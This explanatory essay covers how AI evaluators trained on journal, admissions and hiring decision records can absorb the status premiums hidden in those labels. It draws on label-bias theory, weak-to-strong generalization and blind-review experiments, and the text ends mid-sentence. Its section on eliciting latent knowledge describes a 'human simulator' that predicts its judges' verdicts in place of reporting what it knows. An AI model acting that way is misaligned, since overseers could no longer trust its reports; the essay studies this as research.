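# What AI evaluators learn from records of biased selection decisions

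## Training an evaluator on past decisions: background

An evaluator is an AI model that scores or ranks papers, research proposals or people. Most evaluators today are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, because most of what they judge is text, such as manuscripts, grant applications and CVs. One way to build an evaluator is to train it on a selection record, which is an institution's past decisions paired with the items it decided on. Examples are a journal's manuscripts and verdicts, a university's application files and admissions decisions, and an employer's job applications and hiring decisions. An outcome-trained evaluator is a model that takes its training labels from such records or from later outcomes such as citations.

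The people who made those decisions can be influenced by who submitted the work. A journal may accept a paper from a well-known author, or from one with a friend on the editorial board, that it would have rejected from a stranger. A model trained to reproduce these decisions might therefore learn to recognize good work, the kind of work that well-placed people produce, or some mix of the two, and it is hard to tell which.

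### Why anyone uses past decisions

A programmer can run code against tests, and a proof checker can verify a proof line by line. No comparable check exists for whether a research idea deserves two years of someone's time, or whether an applicant will become a good scholar. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, propose using the record of what each field published, and in which journals, as a substitute. They expect the same approach to work wherever gatekeepers have left a long enough record of their decisions, such as in grants, venture capital, hiring and promotion.

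Gong and colleagues argue that giving a general-purpose model written criteria loses most of what matters, because editors cannot put their own standards fully into words. In their tests, general models working from a written rubric scored close to chance. Past decisions avoid this problem by supplying examples instead of rules, and they are plentiful. For management research, the team recruited 48 journal editors and board members, who supplied 384 ratings, while the journals' back issues supplied 4,479 labelled training examples in the same field. Training the smallest commercial model on one field's examples cost about $10.

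### AI in peer review in 2026

Pressure on reviewers is pushing in the same direction. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. ICML assigned each reviewer one of two rules: no LLM use, or use for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway, compared with 91.5% under the looser rule. A commercial detector of AI text classed only 52.2% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban, and 37.0% for papers under the looser rule. Detectors often mistake polished human reviews for AI text, and survey respondents have reason to underreport their use, so the true rate of rule-breaking probably lies between the two measures.

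Other venues look similar. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) reports that a detector marked about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-written, and that more than 30% of referee reports at the journal *Organization Science* show some AI use. The paper also collects the rules on AI use in reviewing that were in force on 30 September 2026, which differ even within a single discipline. The *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts, while *Contemporary Accounting Research* forbids using it even to tidy the language of a finished report.

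Some conferences now run the AI themselves. The largest case is AAAI-26, a general AI conference, which gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, at under $1 per paper (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The reviews included no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewers. ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, screens papers with LLMs before review starts, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026). NeurIPS, also a machine-learning conference, set up a randomised trial for its 2026 meeting in which reviewers work either alone or with one of two versions of an LLM assistant. CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, is piloting several AI-assisted tools for 2027 (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers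 Review Process*).

Researchers disagree about whether an AI reviewer's comments are better than a person's. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that reviews by the model Claude Opus 4.8 beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they tried. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that another AI did much of the judging and that the former editors who also judged had not read the papers closely enough to assess scientific depth. Most of this dispute is about comments, but a selection decision needs a verdict. King and Worthington themselves list a learned bias towards institution, seniority and fame among the known worries about AI reviewing.

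### One training example

Gong and colleagues sorted the journals of eight social-science fields into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model then boiled each article down to a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the findings, the journal and the authors. One of their worked examples is an article called *Game Over or Game Changer?*, about job applicants who list video gaming on their CVs. In their format it comes out roughly like this, with the pitch shortened and reworded:

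| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Judge this research idea as an expert in social science. Reply with one of four words. |
| Pitch | Gaming may build teamwork and strategic thinking, but recruiters may take gamers for lazy. How a CV that mentions gaming fares is unknown. An experiment compares gaming with volleyball, at ordinary and at high skill, and uses signalling theory to explain how recruiters read such cues. |
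| Answer | limited |

The article's label comes from its journal alone. Hedrih (2025), in *Listing gaming on your resume might hurt your job prospects*, notes that the article appeared in the *Journal of Personnel Psychology*, which Gong and colleagues put in the bottom tier. Every other article from that journal gets the same label, and nobody reread the study to check whether the label fit. The label also doesn't record whether other journals rejected the paper first.

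Supervised fine-tuning means taking a language model that can already read and write, showing it thousands of pairs like this, and adjusting its internal weights so that the recorded answer becomes more probable. In symbols, with $x_i$ for the instruction and pitch and $y_i$ for the recorded tier, training makes this quantity as small as it can:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Only the answer word counts towards $L$, so the model's score in training improves only when its answers match the record better.

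Held-out accuracy is the share of examples left out of training on which the model's answer matches the record. It should be compared with a chance baseline, the score expected from guessing. Gong and colleagues tested on equal numbers of pitches from each tier, so guessing would score 25%. Real accept-or-reject data are rarely so balanced. ICML 2026 accepted 26.6% of its submissions, so a program that always answered "reject" would have matched the record 73.4% of the time.

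Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its hit rate: of all the answers to which it gives 80% probability, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

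$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

A low calibration error helps an editor decide which verdicts to double-check. It does not rule out bias, because an evaluator can be perfectly calibrated about what a biased committee would do.

### What the label mixes together

"Limited" in the table is a proxy label, meaning a recorded label that stands in for an unrecorded target, in this case quality. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the tier "an institutional proxy for field-level evaluation". The quality of the work, the standing of its author, and chance all affect a decision of this kind.

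Chance plays a large part in peer review decisions. The NeurIPS consistency experiment of 2021, which sent some submissions to two separate committees, showed that a paper's fate depends a lot on which reviewers it gets, as Baumann and colleagues recount. Gong and colleagues cite a pooled estimate from 48 earlier studies of journal reviewing that puts agreement between reviewers at 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from luck alone and 1 is full agreement. Some of what looks like chance comes from information that the evaluator lacks. Hedrih reports that the 162 volunteers who played a hiring manager in the gaming study were recruited through social media, and that only 4% of them had ever been one. A referee could well have held that against the paper, but the pitch doesn't mention it.

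The status premium is the extra chance of acceptance that an author's standing brings at equal quality. For work of quality $q$ it is

$$\pi(q) = P(\text{accept} \mid q, \text{high standing}) - P(\text{accept} \mid q, \text{low standing})$$

The argument for using institutional records is that thousands of noisy judgements combine into a clear signal. This holds for random errors, which tend to cancel out. But the premium biases decisions in the same direction every time, so an evaluator learns it more reliably from a larger record.

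Authors can have three kinds of advantage, which often occur together but are distinct. Status is the author's own standing, built on earlier publications, prizes and posts. Prestige belongs to the institution, so even a doctoral student with no publications can benefit from it. Connections are ties between authors and gatekeepers, such as a shared employer, a joint paper or a common adviser. Lu and colleagues measured something close to each in 276 finance papers from two sets of leading meetings. On 82% of the papers, at least one author had already published in a top-three finance journal; on 56%, at least one worked at a top-twenty school; and on 28%, at least one had recently served as an editor or associate editor of a top-three journal. The editorial measure is slightly awkward because a seat on a board is a mark of status as well as a tie to the people who decide. Removing the university's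 name from a manuscript hides the institution's prestige, but an editor who has heard the author present the paper may still recognize it.

"Quality" is also an ambiguous word. Lu and colleagues asked a model to score papers separately for originality, significance, correctness and exposition, and found almost no correlation (0.05) between its correctness and originality scores. According to a well-known guide for referees that they discuss, most submitted papers are correct, so the decision often depends on importance, which reasonable referees disagree about. Someone who thinks a journal overrates novelty will think its record mislabels good work, even if the editors never look at a name. Data from the journal cannot settle that dispute. From here on, "quality" therefore means whatever the institution says it selects for. This definition leaves open whether the institution has chosen the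 right criteria, but it lets us ask whether the institution, or a model trained on its record, actually selects by them.

### How standing can reach a score

An author's status can affect an evaluator's score by two routes. One is the name channel, where the evaluator sees the author's name and affiliation. The model in the study by Lu and colleagues saw both, because it read whole conference papers with the title page attached. Gong and colleagues used name-blind evaluators, which read the text without author names, affiliations or venue.

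The text channel covers all the other ways status affects the score, whether through topic, style, length, polish or other features of the writing. A rich department can buy data that few others have. Someone with the right colleagues learns early which questions are in fashion and which phrases an introduction needs. These advantages remain when an assistant deletes the byline. The extraction rules that Gong and colleagues used help preserve them by requiring the model to keep the authors' exact terminology and original level of theoretical sophistication.

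A side test by Gong and colleagues gives direct evidence that text of this kind carries traces of where it came from. They gave general-purpose models a prompt that described the tiers by listing journals. The models routinely listed journals in their written reasoning and then matched the pitch to a group of journals by style and topic instead of assessing the idea, so the team left that prompt out of its main comparison. Because the models were guessing the venue rather than the author's rank, the test shows only that status could influence an evaluator through the text, not how much it does.

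In a parallel from hiring, volunteers in the gaming study rated an applicant as less hireable when the CV listed gaming than when it listed volleyball, at both levels of skill. The penalty was for a hobby rather than for status, but a model trained on a few thousand such decisions could learn it without seeing a name.

The text channel is also harder to judge than the name channel. A name adds nothing to a paper's argument, but careful prose and rare data may improve the paper as well as signaling its author's standing. An evaluator that rewards them could be responding to quality, standing or both.

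Accuracy will not settle the matter, as some invented numbers make plain. Suppose a test set holds 400 papers, 100 of each kind below:

| Papers | Accepted, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Good, well-known author | 90 |
| Good, unknown author | 50 |
| Weak, well-known author | 20 |
| Weak, unknown author | 10 |

The status premium is 40 percentage points for good papers and 10 for weak ones. Evaluator A accepts every good paper. Evaluator B accepts a good paper only if its author is well known, which it may read from the byline or infer from the prose. Each agrees with the record on 310 of 400 papers, or 77.5%, yet B rejects 100 good papers that A accepts. To tell them apart, one has to compare the scores each evaluator gives to papers of equal quality whose authors differ in standing. This requires a measure of quality that does not come from the record.

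## Theory: what a model learns when labels mix quality and status

The example gave evaluators A and B their rules, but a real evaluator learns its rule in training. A simple equation for the label shows which rule it is likely to learn.

### The label as quality plus premium plus noise

Take one journal. Let $q_i$ be 1 if paper $i$ is good and 0 if it is weak, let $s_i$ be 1 if its author has high standing and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the journal accepted it and 0 if it did not. Then

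$$y_i = a + b\,q_i + \pi\,s_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $a$ is the acceptance rate for weak papers by unknown authors, $b$ is how much quality adds to that rate, and $\pi$ is the status premium, which for simplicity is the same for good and weak papers. The last term is noise from causes such as a tired referee or a hurried editor, and it averages zero for every kind of paper and author. Any error that tends to favour one kind of author is part of $\pi$.

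Suppose the journal accepts 60% of good papers by well-known authors and 40% of equally good papers by unknown ones. With 100 papers of each kind, an estimate of the difference in acceptance rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 10,000 of each, the standard error is 0.7 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of papers, but the estimate still converges to 20 points, so more data doesn't remove the bias.

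Now take the names away, so that the model sees only a text $t$. The training loss pushes the predicted probability towards the acceptance rate of papers with that text, which is

$$P(\text{accept}\mid t) = a + b\,P(q=1\mid t) + \pi\,P(s=1\mid t)$$

The premium remains, but it is now multiplied by the probability that someone who writes such a text has high standing. If texts gave no hint of standing, this product would be the same for every paper and would not affect the ranking. Otherwise, the model that best fits the record gives higher scores to texts with signs of high standing, and these signs raise the score more when they better separate the two groups of authors.

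### An example with 1,000 papers

Suppose 500 papers come from elite universities and 500 from elsewhere. A style cue, such as a fashionable way of opening the introduction, appears in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, regardless of the papers' quality.

| Papers | Number | Accepted | With the style cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, elite | 300 | 180 (60%) | 240 |
| Good, other | 200 | 80 (40%) | 40 |
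| Weak, elite | 200 | 60 (30%) | 160 |
| Weak, other | 300 | 30 (10%) | 60 |

Suppose a name-blind evaluator measures quality perfectly, which is a generous assumption, and also has access to the cue. The journal accepted 160 of the 280 good papers with the cue (57.1%) and 100 of the 220 good papers without it (45.5%), so the evaluator predicts a probability of acceptance 11.7 points higher for a good paper with the cue. For weak papers the rates are 24.5% and 12.9%, which is also a gap of 11.7 points. The equation gives the same figure. Among good papers, 85.7% of those with the cue are elite, compared with 27.3% of those without it, and multiplying that difference by the 20-point premium gives 11.7 points.

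Not every elite paper has the cue, so the average gap between elite and other papers of equal quality is even smaller, at 7.0 points. Measured by average scores, hiding the names has removed about two thirds of the premium.

Decisions need a cutoff, however. With a cutoff of 50%, the evaluator accepts only good papers that have the cue. The table compares this evaluator with a model that uses quality alone and one that sees both quality and affiliation.

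| Model | Agrees with the record | Good elite papers accepted | Good other papers accepted | Papers sorted correctly by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality and cue | 69% | 80% | 20% | 78% |
| Quality and affiliation | 71% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The name-blind evaluator rejects 80% of the good papers from outside the elite and 20% of the good elite papers. The journal rejected 60% and 40%, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 60. It grows because the journal's bias made acceptance somewhat more likely for elite papers, while a cutoff turns that modest difference in probability into acceptance for one group and rejection for the other. The gap also grows if the evaluator has to fill the same 350 places as the journal instead of applying a fixed cutoff. It then takes all the good papers with the cue and picks 70 at random from the good ones without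 it. This accepts 86% of the good elite papers and 45% of the other good ones, a gap about twice as large as the journal's.

Anyone choosing between these models by held-out accuracy would pick the one with the affiliations, or the one with the cue if names were not allowed.

The example assumes that the evaluator judges quality perfectly. Elite authors wrote more of the good papers, so 56% of papers with the cue are good, against 44% of those without it. An evaluator that could judge quality only partly would use the cue even if the journal had been perfectly fair. A model's preference for an elite style therefore does not by itself prove that the record contained a premium, although an unknown author with a good paper is at a disadvantage in both cases.

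### When a model should ignore a feature

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that giving a model every available feature is sound when the proxy label equals the true target plus independent noise. This common recommendation, which assumes that a useless feature does no harm, can fail when the label has a systematic error.

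Call the true target $Y$, the proxy label $Y'$, the features already in use $X$, and the doubtful feature $Z$. One model predicts $Y'$ from $X$ and $Z$, and a simpler one predicts it from $X$ alone. The simpler model does at least as well on $Y$ if, among cases with the same $X$, the larger model's predictions have a negative or zero correlation with $Y$. When the prediction is linear in $Z$, a comparison of signs is enough:

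$$\operatorname{sign}\,\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z\mid X) = -\operatorname{sign}\,\operatorname{Cov}(Y', Z\mid X)$$

The rule is to drop $Z$ if, with the other features held fixed, it is positively associated with the proxy and negatively associated with the target, or the reverse.

Their main example is arrests, which courts use as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed district. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because heavy policing makes each offence more likely to lead to an arrest. It also makes a future arrest more likely. For people with the same arrest record, living in the district therefore predicts more arrests but fewer crimes, so a model trained on arrests predicts crime better without the district as an input.

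The same reasoning applies to academic careers. Suppose two job applicants have equally many papers in leading journals, but one comes from an elite department. If the department's name helped that applicant's papers through review, they are somewhat weaker than the other applicant's, yet the name will also help the next paper get accepted. Among applicants with equal records, an elite affiliation then predicts a higher chance of acceptance but lower quality. This holds only if elite departments are not much better at research. In simulations by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, the extra feature becomes useful again once its direct link to the true target is strong enough.

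They also tested the idea on data from a commercial tool that picks patients for extra care. The tool predicts medical spending as a proxy for need, and white patients tend to spend more than equally sick Black patients. A model with 128 predictors, which left out past spending and demographics, did better than one with 150. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients.

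The rule is harder to apply to an evaluator of papers. It requires the sign of a correlation with true quality, and since nobody has recorded true quality, one has to argue for the sign from knowledge of the field. Polish is also harder to remove from a manuscript than past spending is from a hospital's data, because it isn't a separate column that can be deleted.

### Five ways for a label to miss its target

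An inflated acceptance rate for well-known authors is one kind of label error. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five kinds, and which ones matter depends on the label the evaluator's builders choose.

*Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between the label and the target, as when acceptance stands in for quality. *Intervention effects* arise when the decision changes the outcome. For example, publication in a leading journal brings a paper readers, so its later citations partly reflect the acceptance itself. *Selective labels* are outcomes observed only for the selected items. *Selection bias* means that past decisions favoured some kinds of case, so the data contain few examples of the others. *Confounding* occurs when something the gatekeeper knew but did not record influenced both the decision and the later outcome. For example, an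 editor may have heard the author defend the work at a seminar.

If the decision doesn't affect the outcome, measurement error is the only problem that arises. A model trained on verdicts for all submissions is close to this case, because the verdict works like a rating of the paper. A model trained on citations of published papers is subject to all five problems, even though citations may look like the more objective label.

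Guerdan and colleagues also split model building into two steps. A *measurement model* is the assumption that links the label to the target, for example that a top-tier journal means a top-tier idea. A *prediction model* then learns to predict the label from the text. Held-out data can check only the prediction model, because the held-out labels rest on the same assumption as the training labels. To separate the two, Guerdan and colleagues use the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier work on child welfare in which you imagine that a model predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry you. A model that perfectly predicted a journal's verdicts would still reproduce the status premium in them.

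One partial check is to train a model on one proxy for quality and test whether its predictions also fit other proxies. This check is less useful if the proxies share a bias, since they will then agree with each other. In academic work, acceptance, citations and prizes may all include the same status premium because of the Matthew effect, the tendency of recognised people to receive more credit than others for comparable work.

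### How more data can make things look better and get worse

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) found in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* that a model's bias can appear to shrink as the data grow, even while it is getting worse.

Li and colleagues define label bias as a difference between groups in how often the label matches the target. The labels on the 1,000 papers meet this definition, since the journal's verdict matches quality for 64% of elite papers and 70% of the others. A group can benefit from label bias even when its labels are less accurate, as elite authors do here. Li and colleagues separate three sources of such bias: a label that measures the wrong concept, a measuring instrument that works worse for one group, and prejudice among the people who assign the labels. They note that promotions, when used as a proxy for skill, can both measure the wrong concept and reflect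 managers' prejudice. Acceptance decisions can have the same two problems.

Their first experiment used US census records from 1994, labelled by whether each person earned more than $50,000. About a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. To create a true target, the team relabelled some of the lower-earning women as positive until the two rates matched, as if income had understated what women deserved. A model then started with ten labelled people and added others one at a time, up to a limit of 200, choosing them by a method that seeks both accuracy and fairness. As data came in, the accuracy gap between men and women narrowed when measured against the income labels but widened when measured against the true target. The income labels also made men look like the disadvantaged group, so the fairness method helped the wrong group.

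A second experiment, on 1,471 Twitter posts, gave a similar result. For each post, the team used the label from the annotator with the strongest bias against African American English. As the model was trained on more of these labels, the accuracy gap measured against them closed, while the gap measured against better labels grew.

Both set-ups are deliberately harsh, with a simulated target in one and a worst-case annotator in the other, and the training sets are tiny, so the results don't show how often this happens. But they do show that a fairness check against biased labels can point in the wrong direction. An evaluator's builders could easily run such a check, for example by comparing accuracy on elite and other papers.

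### Training only on the work that got in

A model does not always inherit the bias in its training records, and under some conditions the bias reverses. This can happen when labels are selective, meaning that outcomes are recorded only for people who were selected. A university sees the grades only of students it admitted, and an employer sees the performance only of people it hired. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) analyzes what happens to a model trained on such outcomes when the gatekeeper was biased.

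In their hiring version, a manager estimates each applicant's productivity and hires those above a bar $c$. Applicants from a disfavoured group ($R=1$) have to clear a higher bar, $c+\tau$, where $\tau$ measures the manager's bias. The manager also sees things that the data do not contain. Write $\mu$ for the productivity that one would expect from the recorded features, and $U$ for what the manager's private information adds or subtracts. Then the average productivity of the hired members of the disfavoured group is

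$$\mu + E\,[\,U \mid U \ge c+\tau-\mu\,]$$

This rises with $\tau$ because the people a stricter manager lets through have better hidden qualities. The model's training data doesn't record those qualities, so the model attributes their effect to group membership. The more biased the manager was against a group, the more the model favours it, which Rambachan and Roth call *bias reversal*.

Suppose now that the text of the 1,000 papers reveals nothing about quality, but that years later everyone knows which accepted papers were good. Among accepted elite papers, 180 of 240 were good, or 75%. Among accepted papers from elsewhere, 80 of 110 were good, or 73%, although only 40% of the submissions from elsewhere were good. If the journal had treated everyone as it treated the elite, 57% of the accepted papers from elsewhere would have been good. The premium for elite authors therefore raised the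 apparent quality of papers from elsewhere by 16 points. A harsher journal, which accepted 20% of the good papers and 2% of the weak papers from elsewhere, would have raised their share of good papers to 87%, above the elite's 75%.

The result depends on the label, as Rambachan and Roth prove:

| Label | Training sample | Example from publishing | Gatekeeper's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Selected items only | Citations of accepted papers | Reversed |
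| The decision itself | All items | Accept or reject | Inherited |
| Later outcome, zero if not selected | All items | Citations, with rejected papers counted as zero | Inherited |

The second row fits Gong and colleagues' study better than the first, even though they trained only on published articles. Their label is the journal's tier, which records where gatekeepers accepted the article.

Rambachan and Roth checked the pattern with data on more than 350,000 police searches made under New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They selectively deleted searches to create records with more or less bias against African Americans, and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the models. As the bias grew, a model that predicted contraband among people searched placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two kinds of label placed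 more.

Reversal could happen in publishing only if editors act on *soft information*, meaning true knowledge about quality that a gatekeeper has through acquaintance and that is not in the text. This seems plausible. The theory also requires an unbiased outcome, and citations fit that requirement poorly. If well-known authors attract extra citations for equal work, this pulls the model back towards them, and we cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Hiding names does not settle the direction either. The results still hold if the text fully reveals the group, but Rambachan and Roth show that the gap between groups can move either way if the text reveals it only partly.

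### Predicting the judge

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, has a general version of this problem. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues named it *eliciting latent knowledge*. A model may have information that its human judges lack. If people train it to give answers that the judges mark as correct, it could learn either to report that information or to predict what a judge would say, a failure known as the *human simulator*. Both rules give the same answers wherever the judges are right, so training data from those cases cannot distinguish them.

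A selection record is worse in this respect because it includes the judges' mistakes. In the example above, the model that best imitates the journal agrees with the record on 71% of papers, while the model that uses only quality agrees on 67%, so training favors the simulator.

Still, a model does not always learn everything that its labels reward. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the fallible judge. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. As a ceiling, they trained the same large model on correct answers. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

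$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A student that only copies its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would with correct labels scores 1. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between the two when its supervisor was at the level of the much older GPT-2. Students usually recovered about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to an evaluator's job. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students in later work still do worse than they would with correct labels.

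The students in the OpenAI study agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they did copy some of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, but Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training on the labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. With large gaps between student and supervisor, performance sometimes peaked and then fell during the first pass through the data. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers reduced the copying. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

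### Which errors a strong model copies

The kind of error in the labels matters as much as the number of errors. In side experiments, Burns and colleagues held the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed only where the mistakes fell. When the mistakes were random, a simple student model trained on science questions ended up far more accurate than its labels. When they came from a supervisor whose reasoning the student could reproduce exactly, it was barely more accurate than the labels. When the team added random mistakes on top of that supervisor's own, the student recovered roughly the supervisor's accuracy. As the label equation predicts, the student averaged out the noise and kept the systematic part.

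In another variant, resembling the text channel, the team put the mistakes on the longest items, and students picked up the pattern quickly. In a variant resembling the name channel, they added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt as a hint, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. An author's name is a much weaker hint than the verdict, but it also helps a model predict the judge's decision without reading the paper.

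Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that models have more trouble overcoming consistent errors than random ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the right solution 50% of the probability. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. With errors that all followed one false rule, the figure was between 43.5% and 48.8% depending on model size, and close to 50% once Krestnikov allowed for the shorter length of the wrong solutions. The difference between random and rule-based errors held in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. When rule-based errors outnumbered right solutions four to one, models preferred the error in 90%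 of pairs. As an exception, models partly resisted a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a calculation, and it is unclear why.

Systematic label errors can also do more harm than random ones in other settings. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models learning addition tolerated random replacement of up to 80% of their labels, but did worse when trained on their own biased answers than on randomly corrupted labels of similar accuracy. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports that, for classifiers that work from labelled examples, wrong labels lower performance by 13.2 points more when they all give the same wrong answer than when they are spread across different ones.

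A pattern in label errors is not always harmful. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), labels that a model had generated itself worked better than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. The suspected reason is that the model's own labels fit its existing understanding of the task. This offers little reassurance about status, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about famous universities, and a record that favours those universities may fit a model's existing understanding very well.

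Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, offer a theory that can accommodate both results. They study linear learners, for which the arithmetic is exact. In the simplest case, the student's squared error is

$$\lVert f_{\text{out}}\rVert^2 + \lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2$$

where $f_{\text{out}}$ is the part of the truth that the student cannot represent and $e_{\text{in}}$ is the part of the supervisor's error that it can. The rest of the supervisor's error drops out. In one of their examples two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. A large language model is not a linear learner, so the formula is only a guide. It does suggest that the evaluator's strength is no protection here, because a model able to appreciate a subtle argument can also represent the habits of a well-connected author.

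Balancing the data, a popular remedy, can reduce how much a student model improves on a biased supervisor. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors that had learned a misleading shortcut, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them. The shortcut fails in minority cases, such as a water bird on land. The counterpart here would be a good paper without the elite style. When the supervisor was biased, more balanced new examples meant it labelled more of the cases it got wrong, so the student's advantage over it shrank. In their theory, the student can fail to improve on the supervisor even with unlimited data. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, although with a biased supervisor it did so partly by discarding minority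 cases.

Unlabelled papers, however many, are not enough to determine whether a student trained on a supervisor's labels will be better or worse than the supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the student sees the same inputs and the same supervisor labels, but it beats the supervisor in one and does worse in the other. Any method without correct labels will misjudge at least one of these worlds half the time or more. The number of correct labels needed can be fairly small, since it depends on how many differences between supervisors remain unresolved and not on the size of the student.

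## Experiments that hide or change the author's name for human reviewers

Experimenters can estimate the status premium $\pi$ by giving reviewers the same work and changing only what they know about its author. Reviewers see the author's name in single-blind review but not in double-blind review.

### A Nobel laureate and his unknown co-author

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper written by Vernon Smith, who won the economics Nobel in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so their affiliation could not affect the comparison. The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some received it with only Smith's name, some with only Inoua's, and some with no name. Reviewers could not look up who wrote the paper, because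 Smith and Inoua had not posted or presented it anywhere.

The main comparison uses 313 reports from people whose invitation named no author, so they had agreed to review before they saw a name. Their recommendations, in per cent, were:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23 | 19 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 48 | 28 | 22 | 2 |
| Inoua | 65 | 25 | 8 | 2 |

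The premium is about 43 percentage points in the chance of avoiding a "reject", give or take 12 for random variation in which reviewers answered. About 26 of those points are a bonus for Smith over the anonymous version, and 17 are a penalty for Inoua. In 2018–2020, the journal eventually published 93% of the papers it sent back for revision, so avoiding rejection matters a great deal there.

Reviewers also rated the same figures as more appropriate and the same conclusions as better supported when Smith was listed as the author. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which one good impression raises every other rating. They doubt that personal ties explain the difference, since few of the reviewers could have known Smith and he would never learn who had written a favorable report.

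The 12-point margin does not cover differences between papers, since only one paper was used. That paper was probably more sensitive to a name than most. Reviewers who saw no name were split almost evenly on whether to reject it, so a small influence could change the verdict more easily than it could for a very strong or very weak paper. The contrast between the authors was also about as wide as any in academia, and much wider than between most pairs of authors in a selection record.

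Of the 3,299 people invited to review, 821 agreed and 534 delivered a report, after a notice told them that their reports would also be used in a study of peer review. In two further groups, the invitation itself named the author, as at many single-blind journals. Among people who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 28.5% when it named Inoua, and 30.7% when it gave no name. Those who agreed knowing that the author was Inoua gave milder reviews than those who found out later. When their reports were used, Inoua's disadvantage against the anonymous version was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained. In the records of journals that name the author in the invitation, the premium may therefore be mostly a bonus for famous authors, which still hurts unknown authors wherever places are limited.

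### Experiments with many papers

In *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, Blank (1991) describes a two-year experiment she ran on 1,498 papers submitted to the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal. An assistant removed the author's name and affiliation from every other paper that arrived. Referees were harsher when they did not know the author. Snodgrass's survey of the older literature, *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing*, gives the acceptance rate for papers by men as 15% with names and 11% without.

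Hiding names made little difference to authors at the top departments or at colleges and low-ranked universities. It lowered acceptance rates for authors just below the top and for those outside academia, in some groups by more than 7 points. Snodgrass thinks these papers fall in the grey area where referees most need to use judgement. The blinding may also have failed for the best-known authors. Referees correctly identified an author on 45.6% of the anonymized papers, and authors at top departments are presumably the easiest to recognize.

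Blank compared two random halves of a journal's submissions. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, had each paper reviewed both ways. WSDM is a conference on web search and data mining. The organisers split its reviewers at random into two groups and assigned two people from each group to nearly all of 500 papers, with names visible to one group only. They then used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of a paper's quality, $q$, and modelled the chance $p$ that a reviewer who saw names would give a positive score:

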